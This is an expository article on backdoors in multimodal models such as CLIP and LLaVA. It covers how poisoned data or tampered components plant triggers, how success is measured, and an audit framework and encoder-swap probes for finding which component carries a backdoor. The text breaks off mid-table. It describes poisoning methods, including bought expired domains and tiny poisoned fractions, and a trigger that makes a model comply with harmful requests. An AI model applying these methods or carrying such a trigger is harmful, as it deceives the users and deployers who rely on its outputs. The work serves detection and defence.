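# Detection and exposure of backdoors in multimodal AI models

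## How multimodal models are assembled and how a backdoor gets in

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training or before release. When the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model produces an output chosen by the attacker, called the target. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the rule. Early research dealt with backdoors in image classifiers. Multimodal models work with some mixture of images, text and sound. Developers assemble them from several parts, often from different suppliers, and a finished product may use only some of those parts. A backdoored model can therefore be dangerous in one product and harmless in another.

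### Two designs

Research on multimodal backdoors has concentrated on two designs. The older and simpler one is CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches pictures with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers (a vector). One encoder takes images and the other takes text, and training pushes the vectors of a matching image and caption towards each other. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, define the resulting score for an image $x$ and a text $t$ as the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors, multiplied by a scaling factor:

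$$s(x,t) = \gamma \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Here $u$ is the image encoder's vector for $x$, $v$ is the text encoder's vector for $t$, and $|u|$ and $|v|$ are their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The factor $\gamma$, which is learned in training, scales the cosine. It is the same for every pair, so it never changes which caption scores highest for a given image.

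At each training step, CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the score for all $N \times N$ combinations of image and caption. Training raises the $N$ scores for real pairs and lowers the other $N^2 - N$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, giving more than a billion combinations per step.

The finished model can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into categories that nobody labelled for it. A developer encodes the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", encodes the picture, and picks the phrase with the higher score. Another developer might discard the text encoder and train a small classifier on the image vectors alone. A system built on CLIP can use the image vector, the text vector or the score, and a backdoor may not be visible in all three.

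The other design is the multimodal language model, which answers questions about an image or a recording in ordinary prose. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe its common form in one line:

$$y = L\big(C(E(x)),\, q\big)$$

An encoder $E$ turns an image or sound $x$ into vectors. A connector $C$, also called a projector, maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model $L$ takes the mapped vectors and the user's instruction $q$ and writes the answer $y$, one word fragment at a time.

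The connector is usually by far the smallest part. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many backdoor studies use, it has about 21 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 7 or 13 billion in the language model. Other systems use a connector that selects and compresses the encoder's output, or build the connection into the language model's own layers. Some models convert every kind of input into one common set of tokens and have no separate connector, so much of the evidence about individual components does not directly apply to them.

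The two designs can share an image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses one from CLIP, so a fault in a CLIP encoder can end up in a chatbot.

### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the example that most people in the field still use. The researchers trained a detector of American traffic signs on a dataset of 8,612 images, to which they added altered copies of some images. In these copies, a stop sign had a small yellow square on it and was labelled as a speed-limit sign. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean images. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

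A backdoored sign detector works roughly like two networks side by side, where one recognizes signs and the other detects the sticker and can override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a network because the user has fixed the architecture, so a single set of weights has to perform both tasks. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that activated only when the sticker was present.

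The equivalent in CLIP is a shift in an image's vector. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a backdoor triggered by a small image patch. The similarity between two unrelated natural pictures was typically 0.1, but it rose to 0.78 when both carried the patch. The patch had moved pictures of quite different things into one region of the vector space, close to the captions for the attacker's target.

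Stop signs also feature in the literature on adversarial examples, which are a different problem. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has crafted to exploit a weakness already present in a clean model. With a backdoor, the attacker changes the model and can then pick almost any trigger, even a Post-it note. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a problem even if adversarial examples were solved, reasoning that neural networks normally give special treatment to inputs with particular properties. The two methods can overlap, however. The attack of Wang and colleagues plants a backdoor in the connector and then activates it with inputs crafted by optimisation.

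Ordinary data errors can produce similar behaviour without an attacker. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes CLIP's sensitivity to written words in images to such captions. A strong reaction to a small visual pattern is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor on its own.

Targeted poisoning is closer to a backdoor attack because the attacker tampers with the training data. But the aim is only to make the model misjudge one particular image, whereas a backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger. Targeted poisoning therefore needs fewer poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis needed three among 3 million to get a chosen image into a chosen category 40% of the time.

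### Poisoned data and poisoned parts

An attacker who poisons training data has limited control. Carlini and Terzis assumed someone who can add a few image-caption pairs to a web-scale collection but cannot influence the training run or anything that happens to the model later. With 300 poisoned images among 3 million (0.01%), the trigger worked on zero-shot classifiers 50% of the time, and none of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean images. Attacks have since improved, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of almost 100% with the same share of poisoned data.

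Expressing the poisoned share of a dataset as a percentage may make attacks look harder than they are. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained text-only language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. If image-caption training behaves the same way, which their experiments did not test, a bigger dataset offers little protection.

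Getting the examples into the data is easier than it sounds. Large image-caption datasets are typically lists of web addresses, and anyone who trains a model has to download the pictures again. Some addresses belong to domains that have since expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that someone who bought these domains could control a modest fraction of a dataset. The researchers also checked whether anyone was already doing this and found no sign of it.

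An attacker who poisons the training data cannot directly choose which part of the model learns the backdoor. CLIP can raise the score of a poisoned image-caption pair by moving the image vector, the caption vector, or both. Carlini and Terzis wanted the image encoder to change and had to select their captions with that in mind. The entry point, where the poison came in, can therefore differ from the carrier, the part through which the backdoor acts in use. Carlini and Terzis also found that a backdoor could work when CLIP served as a zero-shot classifier but fail when a classifier used only CLIP's image vectors. They did not explain the discrepancy.

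A supplier of finished parts has much more power. Gu and colleagues consider a malicious trainer who can change the data, the training settings or the weights. The main constraint is that the buyer will test the model and reject it if its accuracy is too low. Xiang and colleagues assume a supplier who can alter a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) before release but cannot control the rest of the victim's system, such as the images it searches or the way it splits text into tokens. Wang and colleagues assume the supplier can alter only the connector, which sits between a clean encoder and a clean language model.

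*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multimodal language models, expresses the difference between the two attackers through the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_b$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean examples, and the second penalises answers other than the attacker's on triggered ones. An attacker who only poisons data must accept the victim's loss function for both terms, with $\lambda = 1$, while one who runs the training can design the second term and choose its weight.

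The benchmark also shows that a backdoor's outward behaviour reveals little about where in the model it is located. In one set of experiments, the trigger was a small image patch, the target was a fixed refusal to answer, and 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The trigger produced the refusal 99.8% of the time when training adjusted only the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5, and 99.6% of the time when it adjusted only the language model.

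### Why parts circulate, and what a downloader can check

People build multimodal models from existing parts because training new ones is expensive. Few organisations can collect 400 million captioned images, as OpenAI did to train CLIP, but anyone can download the weights OpenAI published. PandaGPT accepts several kinds of input. Its connector comes as a separate file, and users download the matching encoder and language model from those models' own publishers.

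Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the best-known site for sharing such files, reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. The site lists CLIP-type models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and the research group LAION, along with versions for fashion and for biomedical images. In August 2026, the page that carries OpenAI's *Model Card* for one version of CLIP showed 6,420,782 downloads in the previous month, even though the card lists any deployed use as out of scope. Automated systems may download the same file many times, so this figure is not a count of users. CLIP also influences models that contain none of its weights. LAION used it to filter the 2 billion image-caption pairs of its LAION-2B dataset, on which other developers then trained CLIP-type models.

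A downloader can see the architecture, the weights and a list of benchmarks, and can run any test for which suitable data exist, but cannot fully check the model's history. OpenAI states in the card that it gathered the data in a "mostly non-interventionist manner" and will not release them. Even when a dataset is public, its list of web addresses does not record which pictures a given training run actually received. The weights are hundreds of millions of numbers, none of which can be read as a rule about yellow stickers.

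### Two numbers

Studies of backdoors normally report a pair of measurements. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i \oplus \tau) = y^{*}\big]$$

Here $x_i \oplus \tau$ is the $i$-th test input with the trigger added, $y^{*}$ is the target, and the bracket is 1 when the model $f$ gives the target and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs the model gets right. For models that write free text, researchers use a score of caption or answer quality instead.

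Neither number means much without the other. A detector that called every sign a speed limit would have a success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be too low for anyone to use it. High clean accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a backdoored model from a good clean one. Average clean accuracy can also hide a large drop in one class. Gu and colleagues built a second version of their detector with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, and its average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but its clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately might well have noticed that drop.

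The success rate needs a baseline too. In a task with ten equally likely classes, a model with no backdoor will choose the target about one time in ten. *BackdoorVLM* therefore reports how often the target appears without the trigger. This comparison shows that one type of attack, meant to make LLaVA-1.5 comply with harmful requests, was less effective than its success rate suggests. The poisoned model complied 32.3% of the time when the trigger, a small image patch, was present and 26.1% of the time when it was absent. The original model had complied 35.6% of the time.

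### Known and unknown triggers

Measuring a backdoor's success rate requires the trigger. An auditor who has the trigger and knows the target can add the trigger to test inputs and see where the backdoor works. Xiang and colleagues can do this because they reproduced the attacks they study, so they can use ordinary measurements to find out which uses of a poisoned checkpoint are dangerous.

Someone who has just downloaded a model is in a much weaker position, because they do not know the trigger, the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) illustrates the gap with text classifiers. When the real triggers were available, the values that clean and backdoored models assigned to the correct label separated clearly. When a large set of candidate triggers was used instead, backdoored models still behaved abnormally,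 but the plots of this result include only the lowest 0.01% of the values. A defender also has to worry about false alarms, which do not arise for an auditor who already knows that the model is poisoned.

Evidence from one situation therefore transfers poorly to the other. If a known trigger fails in one product, that is evidence only about that trigger in that product, and a different trigger in the same weights could still work. A defender who doesn't know a trigger has to look for indirect signs in the model, in its training data if available, or in the inputs it receives during use.

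## Which deployed interfaces expose a backdoor

Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can try it in every way a product might use the poisoned checkpoint. Most attack papers report only one or two such trials, usually on the task the researchers designed the attack for, which is called its native test. Success on the native test shows that the backdoor works, but a company that downloads the checkpoint may use it for a different task.

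Xiang and colleagues built DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation) to measure how strongly a backdoor shows up in those other uses. DIFE gives an exposure score to each pair of a poisoned checkpoint and a deployment interface, which is the particular way a system uses the checkpoint. Examples of interfaces include a photo app that sorts pictures by their image vectors, a search engine that ranks pictures against a typed query, and an image generator that produces several candidates and uses CLIP to pick the best. The checkpoint's weights stay the same across interfaces, which fits common practice. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers typically deploy CLIP as a frozen encoder inside retrieval systems and larger vision-language models.

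### What a valid test needs

Before measuring a pair, Xiang and colleagues settle six things. The table gives their choices for three of the interfaces.

| | Zero-shot classification | Reuse of image features | Text reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component read | Image-text score | Image vector | Image-text score |
| Trigger channel | Patch on the picture, or altered prompt | Patch on the picture | Extra text in the query |
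| Target event | Target category gets the highest score | New classifier predicts the target category | Target item rises in a fixed list |
| Test population | CIFAR-10 test pictures | Pictures given to a classifier trained on frozen vectors | Fixed lists of candidates |
| Reference condition | None | None | Same list, scored without the trigger |
| Metric | Target success | Target success | Change in hit rate or reciprocal rank |

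A backdoor test makes sense only if the interface can accept the trigger and produce the target event. A system that accepts only images cannot receive a text trigger, and a classifier that outputs category names cannot return a particular photograph chosen by the attacker. Xiang and colleagues mark such pairs of backdoor and interface as not applicable and exclude them from any average. A score of zero, by contrast, means that the system received the trigger but it had no effect.

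### Scores for categories, rankings and choices

For an interface that returns a category, the metric is target success, which is the attack success rate under another name. Search engines return ranked lists and need other metrics. Let $r_i$ be the best rank that any target item reaches for query $i$, where 1 is the top, and let $N$ be the number of queries. Xiang and colleagues use the hit rate at $K$ and the mean reciprocal rank:

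$$\text{H@}K = \frac{\text{number of queries with } r_i \le K}{N}, \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_N}\right)$$

Suppose the best target ranks for three queries are 1, 4 and 10. Then H@1 is 1/3, H@5 is 2/3, and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45. If the third target rose from 10th to 6th, H@5 would stay the same but MRR would increase, because MRR depends on the exact best rank for each query.

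Some systems pick one candidate from a small group and discard the rest. For these systems, the metric is Sel@1, the share of groups in which the system picks a target.

A raw score can mislead when targets are common. In one of the retrieval tests, 250 of the 5,000 items were targets, so a random ordering would put a target first 5% of the time and somewhere in the top five about 23% of the time. For rankings and choices, Xiang and colleagues therefore report mainly a signed change from a reference condition:

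$$\Delta m = m_{\text{attack}} - m_{\text{ref}}$$

The reference may be the same checkpoint with a trigger-free query, or a clean checkpoint in the same role.

The signed change also has a weakness, because the largest possible gain depends on the reference. In the text reranking test of ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through poisoned captions, the target already ranked first in 98.5% of the lists without the trigger, so the largest possible gain was 0.015. The trigger lowered the share to 96.0%, a change of −0.025. For Xiang and colleagues' own attack, the share without the trigger was 3.5%, which left room for a gain of 0.965, so we can learn little about which attack is stronger by comparing the two changes.

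Each pair is classed as exposed if its score is high, weak if its score is near zero or near the reference, negative if the trigger pushed the target down, or not applicable. Xiang and colleagues set no numerical boundary between exposed and weak, but most of their results lie so close to one end that this hardly matters. They also warn that a negative score does not mean the checkpoint is safe, since it may be exposed through another interface.

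### Five attacks, six interfaces

The main audit covered five published attacks, all reproduced on one model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open-source version of CLIP loaded with OpenAI's weights. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with airplanes as the default target.

Three of the attacks put a trigger in the picture and aim to move its vector. BadEncoder trains the image encoder directly. ContrastivePoisoning is the data-poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis. Liang-BadCLIP shapes the patch so that it matches the meaning of the target's text. ToxicTextCLIP enters through captions. Bai-BadCLIP combines an image trigger with a specially trained prompt. (Two research groups named their attacks BadCLIP, hence the prefixes.)

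Xiang and colleagues ran each attack's native test and then froze the weights. Four of the attacks achieved their target at least 99.9% of the time, and their models were 97.1% to 97.9% accurate on clean pictures. In the reproduction of ToxicTextCLIP, triggered queries brought a target into the top five only 7.5% of the time, whereas *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao et al., 2025) reported up to 98.68% for first place alone. Low scores for this checkpoint could therefore come from the reproduction as much as from the interface.

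| Checkpoint | Zero-shot classification | Image features reused | Image-text retrieval | Text reranking (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| Bai-BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | not applicable |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 | −0.025 |

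Two other interfaces, classification with a triggered prompt and retrieval of a chosen target with a triggered query, did not apply to any of the five. Half of the 30 pairs therefore have no score. Xiang and colleagues filled most of the text-driven gaps with BadTextTower, their own attack on the text encoder.

With the BadEncoder checkpoint, 99.98% of patched pictures matched the airplane phrase better than any of the other nine in zero-shot classification. A new classifier, trained on the frozen image vectors after the text encoder was discarded, labelled 99.96% of patched pictures as airplanes. In image-text retrieval, however, the exposure score was 0.0001. A buyer who saw only the zero-shot result would expect the backdoor to work in every interface, and one who saw only the retrieval result might think the checkpoint harmless.

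The values near 0.097 are at chance level for ten categories, and a clean model scored 0.0988 in the same kind of test. So Bai-BadCLIP had no measurable effect in ordinary zero-shot classification, but it was fully effective when a new classifier reused the image features. Xiang and colleagues conclude that success in the native test does not establish how risky a checkpoint is elsewhere.

### Same score, different direction

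They explain the contrast between the columns by the component that each interface reads. That cannot be the whole explanation, because by their own specification zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval both read the image-text score. Imagine all the scores in a grid, with a row for each picture $x_i$ and a column for each text $t_j$. Classification looks for the best text in a row, and text-to-image search looks for the best picture in a column:

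$$\text{classification: } \arg\max_j \, s(x_i,t_j) \qquad\qquad \text{search: } \arg\max_i \, s(x_i,t_j)$$

A patch on a picture changes only that picture's row. In classification, the attacker patches the picture being classified, so the change decides the result. When someone searches unpatched pictures with an ordinary typed query, no row has changed and the backdoor stays inactive. A retrieval score of 0.0001 may therefore mean only that the test contained no working trigger. Xiang and colleagues do not state which trigger they used for that column, or which of several permitted metrics they report there.

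Including patched pictures in the searched collection might not be enough to expose a backdoor either. A patched photo of a frog is classified as an airplane if it matches the airplane phrase better than it matches nine other phrases, but to top a search for airplanes it has to match that phrase better than real photos of airplanes do. *BadHash* (2022) makes a similar point about searches that start from a picture. Images with the trigger may form their own cluster, on the target's side of the classifier's boundary but away from the target's real images. The classifier then gives the attacker's answer, while the nearest neighbours in a search come from some other category.

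### Other measurements of reused features and retrieval

In the second column, reused image features expose four of the attacks almost completely, but other evidence conflicts with this result. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail when a new classifier used only the image vectors. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs with "banana" as the target, used a different CLIP model (ResNet-50), and tested a range of attacks, including their own earlier Liang-BadCLIP.

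| Attack | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Image features reused, ImageNet | Retrieval on COCO, top result | Retrieval on COCO, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch (BadNets) | 97.00% | 0.19% | 0.40% | 1.56% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% | 0.31% | 0.73% |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% | 58.90% | 95.94% |

BadEncoder's success rate fell from 89% to about 1% when a new classifier reused the image features. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 3.98%, whereas Xiang and colleagues reported 99.96% on the same dataset.

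Chance variation between training runs is an unlikely cause of the difference. Xiang and colleagues repeated the feature-reuse test with three random seeds for ContrastivePoisoning and Bai-BadCLIP, and the results barely changed. The set-up is a more likely cause. Xiang and colleagues used the ten categories of CIFAR-10 in both their native test and their feature-reuse test, whereas Liang and colleagues planted the backdoor with varied web pictures and then trained classifiers on other datasets. The separate cluster that *BadHash* describes is one possible mechanism. A new classifier is trained only on clean image vectors, so if the patch moves a picture towards the word "banana" but not close to pictures of bananas, the classifier is not especially likely to answer "banana".

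This evidence supports Xiang and colleagues' general conclusion, though it contradicts some of their numbers. The plain patch attack worked 97% of the time in one use and almost never in another. But the evidence undermines the more specific rule that an image-triggered backdoor carries over to any system that reuses the image encoder.

The retrieval figures suggest the opposite. Xiang and colleagues report a retrieval exposure of 0.0001 for Liang-BadCLIP, but Liang and colleagues report that triggered queries returned the target first 58.90% of the time, and 98.53% of the time on SBU, another collection of captioned pictures. Because this attack puts its trigger in an image, the queries were presumably patched pictures and the results were captions. *BadCLIP* (2023), the paper that introduced Bai-BadCLIP, reports successful retrieval with triggered image queries on the Flickr30K dataset,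 whereas the matrix gives 0.0010.

The low retrieval figures for the other attacks are harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues measured retrieval after fine-tuning the models with CleanCLIP, a defence that retrains a model on clean pairs. The defence may have removed much of the backdoor before the retrieval test. In a separate test, CleanCLIP reduced BadEncoder's zero-shot success from 88.97% to 15.23% but left Liang-BadCLIP at 89.60%.

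### Do the zeros in the COCO tests mean safety?

Xiang and colleagues also ran retrieval tests on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They used 200 queries about cars and similar vehicles to search a pool of 5,000 items, 250 of which concerned aircraft. The attacker wanted the car queries to return aircraft. The researchers triggered the backdoor by putting a nonsense string before the query. A second test involved reordering a list of ten candidates, one of which was a target.

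The nonsense string, which is BadTextTower's trigger, raised that checkpoint's H@1 by 0.525 in retrieval and 0.890 in reranking. All six measures stayed exactly the same for BadEncoder, Liang-BadCLIP, ContrastivePoisoning and Bai-BadCLIP.

These four attacks rely on an image trigger, and none of them taught the model anything about the string. Under the framework's rule, a pair is valid only if the trigger can enter through the interface, and here it could not. The main matrix lists targeted retrieval and text reranking as not applicable to these four checkpoints. The stated reason for targeted retrieval is that no text query carries the attack. The COCO zeros should also be marked not applicable.

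The zeros are so exact that the four checkpoints may not have received an altered query at all. Adding a meaningless string to a query normally shifts its text vector a little, even in a clean model, and some candidates change places. In the reranking test, the smallest possible change, one target moving between ninth and tenth place in one of the 200 lists, would change the MRR by (1/9 − 1/10)/200, or about 0.00006, which rounds to 0.0001. The reported change is 0.0000 for all four checkpoints. Either every target kept its place in every list, or the movements cancelled out almost perfectly, or the test compared a clean query with itself, which would give zero for any checkpoint.

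The tests in which CLIP chooses among candidate pictures have a related problem. For checkpoints without a text trigger, Xiang and colleagues compared a clean CLIP with the poisoned one without giving either a meaningful trigger. In one test with 500 groups of six generated pictures, clean CLIP chose the target in 24.8% of groups, BadEncoder in 25.6% (four more groups), and Liang-BadCLIP in 15.6%. These differences show how planting the backdoor changed the model's ordinary preferences, but they don't measure what the backdoor does when someone activates it.

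Xiang and colleagues say that the near-zero results don't make these checkpoints safe in general. They also describe BadTextTower as the only checkpoint with large positive exposure in these tests, but it was tested with its own trigger, while the other four attacks were tested without theirs. The COCO results are good evidence that a poisoned text encoder can redirect a search, but they provide no evidence about image-triggered backdoors in a search engine that accepts pictures as queries.

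Such search engines are a natural setting for the attack. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (2021) describes a shopping site where customers search with a photograph. The site returns matching products unless the photograph has a small pattern in the corner, in which case it returns the product the attacker wants to advertise.

### When outsiders can add pictures

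Xiang and colleagues run all their retrieval tests on a fixed pool that the attacker cannot alter. But many real collections are open, because sellers upload product photos, users post pictures, and companies index documents from the web. In an open collection, the attacker can also plant a picture carrying the trigger patch and wait for other people's ordinary queries to retrieve it. Text-to-image search then becomes a valid test for an image-triggered checkpoint, and the attack succeeds if the patched picture appears in the results.

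Attackers can abuse an open collection without any backdoor. *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval* (2022) laid modified QR codes over harmless pictures so that a CLIP-based search engine showed them for queries they did not fit. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) optimised a single image using 100 random queries. That image then ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, compared with 102 for the natural image that ranked first most often.

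More recent work studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection and gives the results to a language model as evidence. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), the attacker adds one picture per question and has no access to the system's components or to any accompanying text. The picture is an edited version of a relevant one and stays similar enough to the question for the search to find it. The edited detail then leads the language model to a false answer. *FAIRP* (2026) also alters only images, with the aim of manipulating the ranking.

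An auditor who sees a strange picture at the top of the results therefore can't conclude that the checkpoint has a backdoor. The comparison has to include a clean checkpoint. One way to isolate the backdoor's contribution is to add the same pictures with and without the patch, search with both the poisoned checkpoint $P$ and a clean one $C$, and subtract:

$$\big[m_P(\text{patched}) - m_P(\text{plain})\big] - \big[m_C(\text{patched}) - m_C(\text{plain})\big]$$

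Here $m$ is a ranking metric, such as H@10, for the added pictures. The second bracket removes any effect the patch has on a model without a backdoor.

Existing studies of backdoored retrieval cover parts of this situation. The closest in structure, *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), is about text search. The attacker first poisons the search model's training data and later plants a few passages in the searched collection. The poisoned model has learned to match queries that contain the trigger with the planted passages, which also contain it.

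A similar effect is possible in image search. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor patch moved unrelated images close together in the vector space. If a CLIP checkpoint with such a backdoor is used to search by photograph, a patched query should tend to return patched pictures that someone has placed in the collection, whether or not either is close to the attacker's original target. This follows from the geometry but needs to be tested experimentally.

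Other studies do not alter the collection being searched. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) used no trigger and poisoned the training data so that captions about boats retrieved pictures of dogs. On COCO, the highest-ranked dog picture moved from around rank 123 to rank 15, and ordinary retrieval remained about as good as before. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) put 32 backdoors into a text encoder intended for image generation, then used the encoder to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. The paper shows examples of the results when one letter of a query was replaced with a lookalike character. This was an early test of a backdoor outside its intended use, though the examples do not give a success rate.

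The metrics differ too. *BadCM* (2024) scores attacks by targeted mean average precision over the first 5,000 results, which is higher when an attack moves many target items towards the top. H@1 depends only on the first result for each query, so a backdoor that fills the first page with target items can have the same H@1 as one that places a single advertisement at the top.

None of these studies tests an image-triggered CLIP checkpoint by running ordinary typed queries on a collection that contains patched pictures, so the exposure of BadEncoder or Liang-BadCLIP in that situation is unknown. It could be small because a patched picture has to outrank genuine matches, or large because the attacker can upload many patched pictures and needs only one to succeed.

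### One backbone, one main dataset

Xiang and colleagues used a single CLIP architecture, and an attack's success can depend heavily on the architecture. Liang and colleagues prepared poisoned examples for one CLIP model, used them on four other models, and tested classifiers trained on the resulting image features. The simple patch attack succeeded 0.05% of the time on CLIP ViT-B/32, the architecture in the DIFE audit, and 51.43% of the time on FLAVA, which has a different design. BadEncoder succeeded 0.01% of the time on ViT-B/32. These attacks had not been adapted to the new models, so the figures are not a direct check on the 0.9996 in the matrix, but they make it unsafe to assume that the matrix would look the same for another CLIP model.

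CIFAR-10 is also an easy setting for an attacker because it has ten distinct categories and a fixed phrase for each. A shop or photo archive may have thousands of overlapping categories, and its users phrase their queries in many ways. The COCO tests are more realistic but cover only one pair of concepts, cars and aircraft.

The retrieval scores depend on what the pools contain. A poisoned model can only promote items that are present, and the COCO pool had 250 possible targets among 5,000 items. A collection with one target among several million would be a much harder test of H@1. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that different pools, generators and queries could change the values. They note that they did not archive the list of sampled COCO items, so other researchers can repeat the procedure but cannot yet rebuild the exact pool.

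## Local probes that find the component carrying a backdoor

An exposure matrix shows which uses of a poisoned checkpoint are dangerous, but not which component or combination of components carries the backdoor. Replacing the faulty part or judging an untested use requires knowing this carrier. Xiang and colleagues look for it with a branch swap, in which they exchange encoders between a poisoned CLIP checkpoint and a clean one to see which encoder the backdoor moves with.

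### Four combinations

CLIP has two encoders, and each can be clean or poisoned, so there are four possible models. The branch swap measures the attack success rate of all four.

| | Clean text encoder | Poisoned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image encoder | $a_{00}$ | $a_{01}$ |
| Poisoned image encoder | $a_{10}$ | $a_{11}$ |

The first digit stands for the image encoder and the second for the text encoder, with 1 meaning poisoned. The trigger, the test inputs and the metric stay the same, so any difference between the four numbers comes from the encoders.

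Splitting a CLIP checkpoint is easy because the file stores the image encoder's weights under their own label. Everything else belongs to the text side except the scaling factor $\gamma$. Xiang and colleagues keep $\gamma$ from the clean checkpoint, a choice that does not affect classification.

### From four numbers to a carrier

The procedure starts with the signal $|a_{11} - a_{00}|$, which is the difference between the fully poisoned model and the clean one. If the signal is below 0.05, Xiang and colleagues label the case "weak" and stop, unless the attack relies on a special mechanism that calls for a different probe. Otherwise they compute three ratios:

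$$\text{VRS} = \frac{a_{10} - a_{00}}{(a_{11} - a_{00}) + \epsilon} \qquad \text{TRS} = \frac{a_{01} - a_{00}}{(a_{11} - a_{00}) + \epsilon} \qquad \text{CSS} = \frac{a_{11} - \max(a_{10}, a_{01})}{(a_{11} - a_{00}) + \epsilon}$$

VRS is the share of the full effect that the poisoned image encoder produces when paired with a clean text encoder. TRS is the share that the poisoned text encoder produces when paired with a clean image encoder. CSS is the remainder, which appears only when both poisoned encoders are present. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero.

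A ratio identifies the component carrying the backdoor only if it exceeds 0.70 and is at least 0.20 above the second-largest ratio. A dominant VRS points to the image encoder, a dominant TRS to the text encoder, and a dominant CSS to a combination. Xiang and colleagues examine such combinations with component repair, a probe that restores one part of an attack's mechanism at a time.

The three ratios are not independent. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the larger of VRS and TRS always adds up to 1 with CSS, provided the backdoor raises the score:

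$$\max(\text{VRS}, \text{TRS}) + \text{CSS} = \frac{\max(a_{10}, a_{01}) - a_{00} + a_{11} - \max(a_{10}, a_{01})}{a_{11} - a_{00}} = 1$$

If an encoder's ratio is above 0.70, CSS is below 0.30, so the ratio exceeds CSS by more than 0.40. The encoder can then miss the 0.20 margin only if the other encoder also produces much of the effect alone.

For Liang-BadCLIP, the four measurements were 0.0992, 0.9993, 0.0994 and 0.9994, in the order $a_{00}$, $a_{10}$, $a_{01}$, $a_{11}$. The signal is 0.9994 − 0.0992 = 0.9002, far above 0.05. The ratios are:

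$$\text{VRS} = \frac{0.9001}{0.9002} = 0.9999 \qquad \text{TRS} = \frac{0.0002}{0.9002} = 0.0002 \qquad \text{CSS} = \frac{0.0001}{0.9002} = 0.0001$$

The image encoder carries the backdoor. The clean model's score is about 0.10, presumably because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures show airplanes, the target category. Subtracting $a_{00}$ removes the effect of these pictures from the ratios.

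Xiang and colleagues ran the swap on five checkpoints, including their own BadTextTower.

| Checkpoint | $a_{00}$ | $a_{10}$ | $a_{01}$ | $a_{11}$ | VRS | TRS | CSS | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | Image encoder |
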